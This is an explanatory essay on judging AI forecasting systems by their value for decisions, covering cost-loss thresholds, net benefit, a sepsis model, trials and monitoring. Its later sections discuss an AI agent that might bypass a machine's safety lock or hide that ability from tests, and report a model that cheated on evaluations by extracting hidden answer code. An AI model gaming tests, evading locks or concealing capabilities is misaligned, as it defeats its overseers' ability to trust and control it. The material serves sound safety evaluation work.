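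Some users find it easier to choose between results. For a factory with no other information, the invented system would produce the following in an average year:

| Alarm level | Services | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 52 | 0 |
| Between 5% and 30% | 21 | 1.6 |
| Between 30% and 80% | 5 | 6.2 |
| Above 80% | 0 | 10.4 |

Lowering the level from 50% to 20% adds about 16 services and prevents about 4.7 breakdowns. An owner can judge whether the extra services are worth it without thinking about probabilities, and can see how many breakdowns to expect in a year.

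People who can't agree on how to weigh harms against benefits may still agree on a limit to the risk. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* describes how the International Whaling Commission set a quota for Inuit hunters of bowhead whales. Its scientists doubted that members could agree on how to weigh a dead whale against the benefit to the community. They did agree that the risk of the hunt causing the population to decline should be no more than 5%. The commission used this limit for ten years, during which the whale population grew. Most of the policy discussion focused on the one number that met the limit, so a full probability distribution was no harder to use than a single forecast.

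A fixed setting serves people badly when their own knowledge changes from week to week. A user with independent evidence should set the alarm at

odds of the alarm level = odds of the threshold × odds of the base rate / prior odds.

With a threshold of 25% and a prior equal to the 20% base rate, the alarm should sound when the AI's probability reaches 25%. After the rebuild, when the engineer's prior is 5%, that level should rise to 61%. If the machine operator hears a bearing grinding and puts the chance at 50%, the level should fall to 8%. Few people will do this calculation themselves, but the software could ask for their estimate and do it for them.

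#### A default threshold that users can change

Many customers may never fill in a form, so the operator could start everyone at the same threshold and let them change it. The operator would then need to sample some users' costs to estimate roughly how thresholds are distributed, and to know which users are likely to keep the default.

Suppose a third of the factories have a ratio of 0.1, a third 0.25 and a third 0.5, and all of them obey the alarm. If nobody changes the default, an alarm from 30% upwards is worth 0.023 per factory on average, and an alarm only at 80% is worth 0.018. With the right setting for each factory, the average would be 0.043. The lower alarm level is the better default here, but it leaves the factories with a ratio of 0.5 worse off than without the system. Those factories will probably change the setting if they are large firms with maintenance planners. If they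 are small workshops that never open the settings page, the company should ask for their costs before sending them any alarms.

The operator can also learn from ignored alarms. If a factory ignores most of them, the alarm threshold may be too low, or the staff may have information that the system lacks. The operator should ask the factory which is true before changing the threshold. It should also show the probability beside every alarm, so that someone who has just rebuilt a machine can tell an 80% warning from a 30% one.

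## Deciding whether to put a forecasting system into use

Users may gain nothing from a calibrated forecast, even when the operator delivers it well. Before launching a system, the operator should check that users will do better with it than by always acting, never acting or carrying on as they do now. The comparison should use users' actual thresholds, and the gain should exceed the price of the system. The machine forecast saves the factory with a cost-loss ratio of 0.25 about 700 euros a week, so it should refuse a subscription that costs 800 euros a week.

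The test data must include times when nothing happened. Masiwal and colleagues note that many tests of weather models start each forecast shortly before a known event, which makes false alarms hard to count. The monsoon also starts only once a year, and most AI weather models had trained on data up to about 2018, which left about six seasons for testing. The team therefore also ran the models on the seasons from 1965 to 1978. AI models need little enough computing that the exact version to be used can be rerun on past seasons, whereas such tests of conventional models often use a different set-up.

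### Relative economic value

Weather and river forecasters usually summarise the comparison as relative economic value, the measure that relative utility value extends to risk-averse users:

(expense with baseline − expense with forecast) / (expense with baseline − expense with perfect forecast).

The baseline is the cheaper of always acting and never acting. For the factory at 0.25, the result is (0.20 − 0.13) / (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.47, so the system saves it 47% of what a perfect forecast would. The result is 0.38 for the factory at 0.1, 0.30 for the one at 0.5, and 0 for those at 0.02 and 0.9.

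To calculate relative economic value for probability forecasts, analysts often try many action thresholds and keep the one that gave the best result at each cost-loss ratio. Laugesen and colleagues warn that this overstates the value, because users would have to know the best threshold before the events happened. Suppose the system's 30% forecasts come true only 20% of the time. The factory with a cost-loss ratio of 0.25 gets a relative economic value of 0.31 if it takes these forecasts at face value, but an analyst who picks the best threshold afterwards would report 0.43.

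### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers more often use net benefit, which counts correct and false alarms:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

TP (true positives) is the number of correct alarms, FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms, n is the number of cases and t is the user's action threshold. The threshold determines the weight given to false alarms, t/(1 − t). A doctor who starts treatment at a 10% risk is willing to treat nine people unnecessarily for every one who needs it, so each false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a correct alarm.

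The factory with a threshold of 0.25 services its machine in 40% of weeks. That 40% is made up of 17% in which the machine would have failed without service and 23% in which it would have kept running, so the net benefit is 0.17 − 0.23 × (0.25/0.75) = 0.093. Never servicing has a net benefit of 0 by definition, and always servicing has a net benefit of 0.20 − 0.80 × (0.25/0.75) = −0.067.

Multiplying net benefit by (1 − t) × L converts it into money for a risk-neutral user. A correct alarm saves the loss L but still requires a service costing C, so it is worth L − C, which equals (1 − t) × L. For this factory, the result is 0.093 × 0.75 × 10,000 euros, or about 700 euros a week, the same figure as before.

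A decision curve plots the net benefit of each strategy over a range of thresholds. For the factories, including one that already acts on its own vibration sensor whenever it is noisy, some points on the curves are:

| Threshold | Never service | Always service | Follow the sensor | Follow the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.067 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
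| 0.5 | 0 | −0.600 | −0.060 | 0.060 |

At thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25, the system easily beats always and never servicing but only equals the sensor.

### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

A hospital case shows how much this comparison can matter. Hundreds of hospitals used a model sold by Epic, an American patient-records software company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted an alarm if the score reached 6.

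Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model gave alarms in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. An AUC of 0.5 means a model ranks cases no better than chance.

These counts imply 843 correct alarms and 6,128 false ones. If a hospital is willing to examine ten patients to find one with sepsis, the threshold t is 0.1 and the model's net benefit is 0.022 − 0.159/9 = 0.004. That is higher than the net benefit of examining nobody (0) or everybody (−0.037), so the model passes two parts of the test. It passes both for any t between about 0.05 and 0.12.

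But doctors were already treating most of these patients. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, so the alarm could have added at most 183 cases. If every false alarm had led to an extra examination, staff would have examined about 34 patients for each new case. The alarm would then have been worth adding only for a hospital with a threshold below 3%. The number of extra examinations per new case may be somewhat lower, because doctors were probably already examining some of the falsely flagged patients.

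Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune its sepsis model before using it. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first.

### Why accuracy rankings are not enough

The system with the best general accuracy score may not be the best one for a particular operator's decisions. In *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared an AI weather model with the European weather centre's conventional model on three simulated decisions: protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat, and promising an amount of wind power a day ahead. The two models had similar general scores for temperature, but the AI model predicted the costs of frost decisions better for crops that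 die only in severe cold. This advantage shrank or reversed for more sensitive crops. For wind power, the AI model had slightly worse general scores, but its forecasts led to slightly lower costs.

The researchers invented the cost functions and used a single year of forecasts. They also scored the two models against different records of the actual weather, so small differences between the models may not mean much. Still, the models' ranking changed from one task to another, which is a good reason to test each system on the decision it will support.

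Flu forecasts show a larger reversal. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026) imagined a health authority that can pay to prepare for a severe flu season, for instance with a vaccination campaign. A season was severe if flu-like illness peaked at more than 6.6% of outpatient visits. Each forecast was made in the first week that illness rose above its usual baseline. The researchers used relative economic value to compare American forecasting models with an authority that relies on the historical 32% probability of a severe season.

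A model called CU-BMA had the highest average value, 0.47, although it had the second-worst accuracy score of the seven models in the original forecasting contest. The most accurate model averaged −0.10, so by this measure an authority would have done better using the historical probability. One reason for the mismatch is that common accuracy scores penalize overestimates and underestimates equally. Suppose two forecasts err by the same amount in opposite directions, and only the higher one leads the authority to prepare. Gerlee and colleagues prove that the expected expense with the high forecast minus that with the low one is L × (C/L − p), where p is the true probability. The high forecast is therefore cheaper whenever p exceeds the cost-loss ratio, C/L.

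The ranking of the models is based on only seven seasons, one of them severe. CU-BMA gave that season a 54.5% chance of being severe and every other season less than 39%. An authority with a ratio of 0.5 would therefore have made the right choice every time and got a value of 1. If the forecast for the severe season had been 49%, the value would have been 0.

The average can also mislead, because ratios that no health authority has can dominate it. Gerlee and colleagues had no estimate of the authority's real costs, so they averaged over ratios from 0.05 to 0.95. At a ratio of 0.9, even a perfect forecast saves very little, and a single needless preparation in seven seasons lowers the value by 9.

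### Whether to test further

The measured benefit of a system is uncertain when the test is small. In *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022), Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues use a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They fitted it to 17,796 patients outside the United States and tested it on a random sample of 500 American patients. Doctors would treat patients more aggressively if their predicted risk was above 2%. At that threshold, using the model had a net benefit of 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone aggressively.

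The difference of 0.002 comes from very few patients. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for a sample of 500 patients from the same trial, 43 of whom died. The model put 2 of the patients who died and 147 of the survivors below the 2% threshold. Compared with treating everyone, using the model would deny treatment to 2 patients who needed it and spare 147 who didn't. At this threshold, sparing 49 patients counts as much as correctly treating one, so sparing 147 counts as much as correctly treating 3. Subtracting the 2 who were missed leaves a net gain of 1 patient in 500, or 0.002.

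The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0050 to 0.0055. A risk-neutral decision maker should still choose the model, because doctors have to treat patients in some way today and the model has the highest expected net benefit. Many researchers would instead conclude from the interval that the model has not shown a benefit. The uncertainty matters for the separate decision of whether to collect more data.

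To value more data, the 2022 paper draws 500 patients at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and does this 10,000 times. Each draw represents one way the truth might be. Using the model was best in 75.9% of the draws and treating everyone was best in the other 24.1%. Someone who knew the truth would switch to treating everyone in those 24.1%. The average gain from switching, counting zero for all the other draws, is the expected value of perfect information:

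EVPI = E[max(0, NB of model, NB of treating all)] − max(0, E[NB of model], E[NB of treating all]).

It came to 0.0005, or one correctly treated patient per 2,000 decisions. The United States has about 800,000 heart attacks a year, so that is 400 patients a year nationally. For a hospital that sees 400 heart attacks a year, it is one patient every five years. A national body therefore has a much stronger reason to pay for another study than any single hospital does.

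Perfect information would take an infinitely large study. The 2024 paper calculates the value of a study of a given size by simulating its possible results and the decision that would follow each one. At the 2% threshold, further testing could gain at most 0.00125, and a study of 1,000 patients would be expected to gain 0.00101, about four-fifths of that. Increasing the study size beyond 4,000 patients would add almost nothing. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, more testing had no value because the model was clearly the best choice.

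The maximum of 0.00125 is more than twice the earlier 0.0005 because the later calculation started from a neutral prior, which is equivalent to adding one correctly flagged death and one missed death to the data. This lowers the estimated share of deaths that the model catches from 95% to 93% and shrinks its advantage over treating everyone from 0.002 to about 0.0002. The two options are then nearly equal, so learning which is better is worth more. Because the estimate depends so much on one hypothetical missed death, it is only a rough guide to the value of a study.

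Sadatsafavi and colleagues also count only the uncertainty from a small sample, so their method would not have warned a hospital that the sepsis model would do worse on that hospital's patients than Epic's figures suggested. Detecting such a gap requires testing the system where people will use it.

### Silent trials, staged release and lasting mistakes

In a silent trial, the system makes live forecasts but nobody acts on them. This can reveal faults that don't show up in old records, such as readings that arrive too late to be useful, or an input that staff fill in only once they suspect the problem. The operator also sees what happens when nobody intervenes. However, users have to wait for any benefit.

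Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how easily users can go back. Suppose a factory sees a 70% chance that a system will save it 700 euros a week and a 30% chance that it will cost it 500 euros a week. One year of either normal use or a silent trial would settle the question. The expected gain over five years is then:

| Plan | Factory can stop after a year | Factory is committed for five years |
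|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 119,600 euros | 88,400 euros |
| Silent trial for a year, then adopt only if it works | 101,920 euros | 101,920 euros |

If the factory can stop using the system later, it should adopt it now, because a bad result costs it only one year of losses. If it can't, it should run the trial. A factory might be unable to go back because it has signed a long contract or dismissed the inspector who knew the machines. It could also make the decision reversible by keeping the inspector for a year, which is worth up to 31,200 euros if it would otherwise adopt now without being able to stop.

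The calculation treats money lost in the first year as an ordinary expense. But if the first year's mistakes would kill patients or bankrupt farmers, stopping later doesn't undo the harm. The operator then has to count those losses in full, which makes a silent trial more attractive even when the system is easy to switch off.

Staged release is a compromise in which a few users get the system first, as AI companies often arrange for new models. If the operator picks those users at random, the rest form a fair comparison group. With 10 factories out of 200, a bad system would cost 5,000 euros a week instead of 100,000. But the operator learns little about rare faults from a small release. If a serious fault occurs once in 1,000 machine-weeks, the operator has only a 12% chance of seeing one at ten factories in three months. The operator should therefore not take a pilot without serious faults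 as proof that they won't happen later.

### When users' interests conflict

A system can help most users and harm others. For equal numbers of factories with ratios of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 that all obey the alarm, the weekly value to each, as a fraction of the loss from a failure, is:

| Alarm | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At forecasts of 30% and above | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.023 |
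| At 80% only | −0.03 | 0.055 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| At each factory's own threshold | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.043 |

An operator that must use one alarm level and wants the highest average benefit would choose 30%. Aitken and colleagues use a stricter criterion for the monsoon programme, calling a forecast useful only if no farmer is worse off on average for receiving it and at least one is better off. Neither single alarm meets this criterion, but an alarm set at each factory's own threshold does.

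The average also depends on how the operator calculates it. If a failure costs 10,000 euros at the first two factories and 100,000 at the one with a ratio of 0.5, the alarm from 30% upwards loses an average of 667 euros per factory, while the 80% alarm gains 1,083. An average in euros therefore gives the most weight to the users with the most money at stake, while an average per user can hide a ruinous loss to one of them.

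The stricter criterion has a weakness too: one customer who misuses the alarm could block a system that helps thousands. When the losses are only money, the operator can avoid this by compensating the losers, but compensation can't restore someone's health. If a failure costs every factory 10,000 euros, sounding the alarm at 30% or above leaves the first two factories a total of 1,000 euros a week better off and the third 300 euros worse off, so a weekly rebate of 300 euros to the third leaves nobody worse off. A reasonable approach is to require that no identifiable group of users is worse off after any compensation, and then to choose the remaining option with the highest average benefit.

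The operator's incentives may not match either criterion. Customers notice when a machine breaks down without a warning, but they rarely find out that a service was unnecessary, so an operator that worries about complaints will set the alarm threshold too low. The factory at 0.5 that acts on every alarm from 30% upwards has breakdowns in 3% of weeks instead of 20%, but it loses 300 euros a week. The operator could still truthfully advertise 85% fewer breakdowns.

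Errors also harm people who don't use the system. When nurses respond to a false sepsis alarm, other patients wait longer. Net benefit includes that harm only if the hospital allowed for it when choosing the threshold. Before launch, the operator should list who each type of error would harm and check that someone involved in the decision has a reason to care about that harm.

### What one season's results can show

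Comparing the incomes of people who received a forecast with those of people who did not is not always a reliable way to judge the forecast after launch. Aitken and colleagues explain why, and what to measure instead, in Propositions 3 to 6 of their paper.

An experiment in one season generally can't estimate the expected value of a forecast, even if it includes millions of farmers (Proposition 3). Suppose the forecast gives an 80% chance of a regional flood, farmers take precautions, and no flood comes. The experiment will measure the cost of the precautions very precisely and find no benefit. Adding more farmers won't help, because they all had the same weather. An evaluator would have to pool results over many years and regions. Forecasts of machine failures in factories are easier to evaluate if the machines fail independently, because in any week some will fail and most will not.

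A good forecast can reduce a risk-averse user's average income (Proposition 4). In the paper's example, a farmer without insurance earns 100 in a normal year and 0 in a drought. With insurance, the farmer earns 81 and 16. The chance of drought is 10%, and the farmer's utility is the square root of income. Without a forecast, the farmer averages 90 in income and 9 in utility if uninsured, compared with 74.5 and 8.5 if insured, so the farmer doesn't insure.

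Now the farmer gets a forecast that correctly rules out drought in 80% of years and gives it a 50% chance in the other 20%. The farmer insures only in those risky years. Average income falls to 89.7, but utility rises to 9.3, which raises the certainty equivalent from 81 to about 86.5. An evaluator who looked only at income would conclude that the forecast had left the farmer slightly worse off.

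Propositions 5 and 6 give a reason to measure whether forecasts change users' decisions. If a calibrated forecast includes everything that users believe the forecaster shares with them, a user who changes a decision because of it switches to a choice with higher expected utility. Other forecasts can't make that user worse off on average, since the user can keep to the old choice. So, on average, the number of users who change a decision after one forecast is at most the number who benefit from the forecasts overall. This assumes that users are never indifferent between two choices, since an indifferent user might switch without gaining anything.

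If evaluators can observe every relevant decision, a test based on decisions is at least as good at detecting a benefit as one based on incomes (Proposition 6). This is because a forecast can affect a farmer's income only by changing the farmer's decisions, and pests, prices and luck add noise to income.

#### When a changed decision is good evidence

The argument depends heavily on its conditions. A factory can change its decisions and lose money if it replaces its sensor with the constant 20% forecast, trusts a 30% forecast when the event happens only 20% of the time, or services at 30% when its threshold is 50%. The number of changed decisions therefore measures influence, and the evaluator needs separate evidence that the influence was good.

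Calibration is easier to check than understanding, and can be tested with data from a silent trial. To check understanding, the operator can ask users, after they read the message, how likely they think the event is and what they would do at several other probabilities. The operator can also look at how users' decisions vary with the forecast. A factory that services its machine more often after any forecast, whether 5% or 80%, is probably reacting to being contacted, while one that services it more at 80% and less at 5% is probably using the number.

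Differences in prior knowledge allow a sharper test of whether users understand a forecast. In the Telangana trial, farmers who had expected an early monsoon planted less after the forecast, and those who had expected a late one planted more, as they should have if they understood it. But a response in the right direction may still be too large or too small. The operator could ask a sample of users for their costs and check whether they changed their decisions at roughly the probability those costs imply.

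Counting decisions also doesn't show how much anyone gained. A thousand factories that each gain one euro would count for more than ten that each gain 700 euros. The operator can use decisions to show that a forecast is useful to someone, but still needs estimates of costs and losses to decide whether the forecast is worth its price.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

A system that passed every test can still get worse as machines age, factories change their routines or a supplier replaces a sensor. The operator should keep checking the forecasts after launch and decide before launch what results would make it withdraw them. Otherwise it will have to make that decision when it has customers to lose and a motive to explain away bad results.

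The users' thresholds give useful limits on how far the true failure rate can differ from the forecast. For the factory with a threshold of 0.25, servicing the machine at a forecast of 30% is no longer worthwhile if the true rate falls below 25%. Running the machine at a forecast of 5% becomes a mistake for the factory with a threshold of 0.1 if the true rate rises above 10%. If 200 factories use the system and all of them leave the machine alone at 5%, the operator gets about 1,560 cases a quarter, and the standard error of the observed failure rate is 0.6 percentage points. The operator would then notice a rise to 10% almost at once, provided failures are independent.

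The 30% forecasts are harder to monitor, because factories that service their machines don't find out whether the machines would have failed. If a third of the factories have a ratio of 0.5 and keep running, they supply about 260 cases a quarter, and the standard error is 2.8 points. A fall from 30% to 25% would take two or three quarters to show up clearly. When the forecast is 80%, nearly every factory services its machines, so the operator has to rely on mechanics to record whether the parts they replace were about to fail.

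Repeated checks also produce false alarms about the system. If the operator checks every quarter and acts whenever a rate is two standard errors worse than forecast, a good system has about a 37% chance of failing at least one of 20 checks. With a limit of three standard errors, the chance is about 3%. The operator could investigate at two standard errors and suspend the affected advice at three. If mistakes would be hard to undo, the operator should suspend at two and accept more interruptions.

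Suspending the system is safe only if users can return to what they did before. Factories should keep their sensors working, and hospital staff should keep practising how to recognise sepsis without an alarm. The rules should specify who can suspend the system and what users will be told to do instead. They may also allow the system to be withdrawn from some users, such as factories with a new type of machine, while everyone else keeps the forecasts.

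When the operator retrains or replaces the model, the old version's record is no longer enough to justify using the new one. The new version should run alongside the old one, with its forecasts hidden from users, until there are enough cases to compare the two at the users' thresholds.

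## Setting a prior when an AI system's capabilities are disputed

An operator can check machine forecasts against thousands of past weeks, but it has no such record when deciding whether to release a new AI system that might have a dangerous capability. The system either has the capability or doesn't, yet people who have read the same test reports can give very different probabilities that it does.

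Suppose the company that monitors the machines wants to supply an AI agent that also adjusts their settings. A software lock keeps each machine below its safe speed, and nobody knows whether the agent could bypass it. Withholding the agent would cost the company 100,000 euros. Releasing an agent that can bypass the lock would cost 5 million euros on average. Under the cost-loss rule, the company should release the agent only if the probability that it can bypass the lock is below 100,000 / 5,000,000, or 2%.

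The company asks two assessors how likely it is that the agent can break the software lock. The worried one says 50%, because similar agents have broken such locks elsewhere. The confident one says 5%, because the agent has never shown any skill at this kind of task. A team then spends a week trying to get the agent to break the lock. The team has a 90% chance of discovering the capability if the agent has it (the test's sensitivity), and will find nothing if the agent lacks it.

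### When a test finds nothing

The team finds nothing. This result is certain if the agent is harmless and has probability 1 − s if it is dangerous, where s is the sensitivity. The odds rule therefore gives

new odds = prior odds × (1 − s).

| Sensitivity | Worried assessor, from 50% to | Confident assessor, from 5% to | Advice at a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 2.6% | both hold back |
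| 90% | 9% | 0.5% | they disagree |
| 99% | 1% | 0.05% | both release |

To find where the dispute stops mattering, set the new odds equal to the odds of the release limit, which are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. An assessor should release the agent when

s ≥ 1 − 0.0204 / prior odds.

The worried assessor's prior odds are 1, so she needs a sensitivity of about 98%. The confident assessor's are 0.053, so he needs only 61%. Their different priors lead them to different advice only when the sensitivity is between those two values. They would agree at any sensitivity if the team had found a way to break the lock, since both would then be certain of the danger.

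A sensitivity of 98% is hard to demonstrate. The company could run the test on agents that it knows can break such locks and count how many the team catches. If the team caught all 20 agents in such a trial, the true sensitivity could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence. The team would have to catch about 149 in a row to support a claim of 98%.

Doubts about the test also matter more than one might expect. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that the sensitivity is 99% and a 10% chance that it is only 50%. The average chance of missing the capability is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, and the worried assessor's probability falls only to 5.6%.

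Repeating the test helps if the misses are independent. Two independent tests with 90% sensitivity are as good as one with 99%. But if 5% of dangerous agents would hide their ability from every test the company can think of, no number of tests can push the combined sensitivity above 95%, and the worried assessor's probability can never fall below 4.8%.

### Ways to proceed without an agreed prior

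#### Break-even priors

The assessors only need to agree on whether the prior is above or below the break-even value. For a test with 90% sensitivity, that value has odds of 0.0204 / 0.1 = 0.204, a probability of 17%. Anyone with a higher prior should hold the agent back, and anyone with a lower one should release it. Assessors at 20% and 80% therefore agree on holding it back, and assessors at 1% and 15% agree on releasing it. The break-even prior falls to 4% for a test with 50% sensitivity and rises to 67% for one with 99%, so if the assessors remain on opposite sides, a better test may cost less than further debate.

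#### Reference classes

An assessor can start from how often similar systems turned out to have the capability. Suppose 3 of 20 earlier agents with similar scores on inexpensive tests could break locks. The raw frequency is 15%, just below the break-even prior. Adding one success and one failure, a common correction for small samples, raises the estimate to 4/22, or 18%, just above the break-even prior.

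The choice of reference class matters more than the correction. If only five of those 20 agents were about as large as the new one, and those five include all three that broke locks, the frequency is 60%. New AI systems are also often more capable than everything in the class, so a simple count of past cases gives too low an estimate.

#### Pooled judgement

The company could also average the two priors. The ordinary average of 50% and 5% is 27.5%, which the test lowers to 3.7%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 19%, which the test lowers to 2.2%. The company would hold back under either method, but only narrowly under the second.

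With ordinary averages, the result also depends on whether pooling happens before or after the assessors update on the test. Pooling first gives 3.7%, while averaging their updated probabilities of 9.1% and 0.5% gives 4.8%. The results differ because the confident assessor better predicted that the team would find nothing, giving this a probability of 95.5% against the other assessor's 55%. Weighting each updated probability by the probability that assessor gave to finding nothing produces 3.7% again. Averaging log odds gives the same result whether pooling happens before or after the update.

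Averages can be manipulated too. If three colleagues with the same evidence as the confident assessor join the panel and also say 5%, the average prior drops to 14%. The company would then release the agent without any new evidence.

Averaging forecasts can mislead even when each forecaster is calibrated. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give an example with two weather forecasters. One gives a 1/3 chance of rain for the first two-thirds of a period and 2/3 for the rest. The other gives 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 after that. Both can be calibrated only if it rains on two-thirds of days in the first and last thirds, and never in the middle. The average forecast is 1/2 in the outer thirds and 1/3 in the middle, so it is wrong throughout. Guo and colleagues show how to choose the action with the best guaranteed result, given what calibration implies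 about the forecasts jointly. The method requires forecasters known to be calibrated, and assessors of new AI capabilities rarely have a long enough record to show that.

Pooling experts' forecasts at least shows how much uncertainty a single expert's forecast leaves out. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a survey of forecasts about AI, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. If variation means variance, a range that covers the whole panel's views is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's.

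#### A record without failures

If the agent can run somewhere that a failure would do little harm, its record can replace part of the argument. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from the study of safety-critical software, asks the assessors to agree on as little as possible. In a simple version, each assessor states only a probability θ that the agent will never break the lock. If it can fail, it does so with some unknown probability x per task. After n tasks without a failure, the chance that the next task fails is

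(1 − θ) × x × (1 − x)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − x)ⁿ].

The method then uses the x that makes this chance largest. A very large x would almost certainly have shown up already, and a very small x does little harm on the next task, so the worst value lies in between, a little over 1/n.

After 1,000 clean tasks, the chance of failure on the next one is at most about 1 in 3,600 for the worried assessor (θ = 50%) and 1 in 53,000 for the confident one (θ = 95%). Ten times as many clean tasks would lower both limits tenfold. If the company can accept a 1 in 50,000 chance, the confident assessor is satisfied after about 950 clean tasks and the worried one after about 14,000, so satisfying both takes about 13,000 more tasks than satisfying the confident one alone.

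The result is much less reassuring for a product that will be used heavily. After n clean tasks, the worried assessor's chance of at least one failure in the next n tasks is at most 17%. Over the next 1,000 × n tasks, the limit rises to almost 50%, which is where she started, because a failure rate too low to notice in the trial can still cause a failure over many more tasks. The calculation also assumes that later tasks resemble those in the trial. For example, an agent that breaks the lock only when a saboteur asks it to could run for years without a failure among honest users.

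### Ambiguity and worst-case rules

The company might instead keep the whole range of priors from 5% to 50%. Many people dislike this kind of ambiguity more than a known risk. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. No single probability of red in the second urn can justify both choices.

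Sarma and colleagues describe several rules for this situation. The principle of indifference treats every forecast as equally likely and averages them. Its critics object that it doesn't distinguish a well-supported 50% from a 50% that stands for ignorance, doesn't account for people's dislike of ambiguity, and gives an answer that depends on how many forecasts are available, as it did when the three colleagues joined the panel.

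Maximin expected utility picks the action whose worst expected result across the priors is best, like the cautious rule for partly calibrated forecasts. After the 90% test, the probability ranges from 0.5% to 9.1%, so releasing the agent has an expected cost of between 26,000 and 455,000 euros. Holding it back costs 100,000 euros under every prior, which is less than the worst case for release, so the company holds it back. The optimism-pessimism rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected results. Under this rule, the company would release the agent only if it put more than 83% of the weight on the best case.

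#### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian, who uses a single prior and updates it with Bayes' rule, can object that worst-case rules give control to whoever has the most extreme opinion. If a third assessor says 99%, the test lowers this only to 91%, and the company would need a test with a sensitivity of 99.98% before it could release anything. The rule can also switch to recommending release if someone imagines a bad enough result from holding back. If holding back might cost 500,000 euros instead of 100,000, its worst case is worse than that of releasing.

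A worst-case rule can also make free information harmful. Suppose everyone agrees on a 1.5% probability that the agent can break locks, so the company plans to release it. A supplier then offers a free scan of the agent's internal activity that shows red for half of all agents and green for the other half. Nobody knows which colour goes with the ability to break locks, so after either result the probability could be anything from 0 to 3%. The worst case is now 3%, and the company does not release the agent, whichever colour it sees. It would have paid up to 25,000 euros not to look. A Bayesian who thought the two colours equally likely to signal danger would stay at 1.5% and release the agent.

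A defender of worst-case rules can reply that the company should choose a whole plan before the scan. Planning to release whatever the colour has an expected cost of 75,000 euros under every hypothesis about the colours, because any extra danger after red means less danger after green. That plan beats holding back, and the scan does no harm. However, the company has to keep to the plan even after seeing red, when the probability may have doubled.

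The defender can also point out that choosing a single prior is still arbitrary. In the lock example, the choice between a 5% and a 50% prior decides the release, and a company that reports only its final probability hides that choice. This reply is convincing if there is no good reason to prefer one prior. It is weaker against the problem of extreme opinions, because somebody still has to decide whose opinions belong in the range. The company can reduce this problem by fixing the range before the test and requiring a written reason for each end.

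### Disputed measurements and forecasts

Better measurement would settle many of these disputes, but people can also disagree about what a measurement means. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got three estimates:

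| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

Whether to count cheating on a test as success or failure depends on what the result will be used to decide. An employer who wants honest work should count it as failure. Someone who worries that a model could escape its restrictions has a reason to count it as success, because finding a hole in the test takes similar skill to finding a way around restrictions.

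METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This reference-class reasoning may well be sound, but METR's own test would give someone who thought a sudden jump was likely little reason to change their mind.

A clean test result can be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught Sol's bad behaviour, but warned that it might worry more if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose a model that hides its intentions passes a behaviour test 99% of the time, while an honest but clumsy one passes 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 1.24, which raises the probability that the model is hiding its intentions from a prior of 50% to 55%.

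#### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models, with safety filters off. They had eight weeks to complete five tasks. The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%).

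This is limited evidence that AI gives beginners no help, because hardly anyone in either group succeeded and the trial therefore had little power (the chance of detecting a real difference). Hong and colleagues calculate that its power was about 36% if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if AI tripled them. If the trial would find an effect 5% of the time when there was none, failing to find one has a likelihood ratio of 0.64 / 0.95 = 0.67 for a doubling versus no effect. Someone who thought the two equally likely should lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. For a tripling, the probability falls from 50% to 22%.

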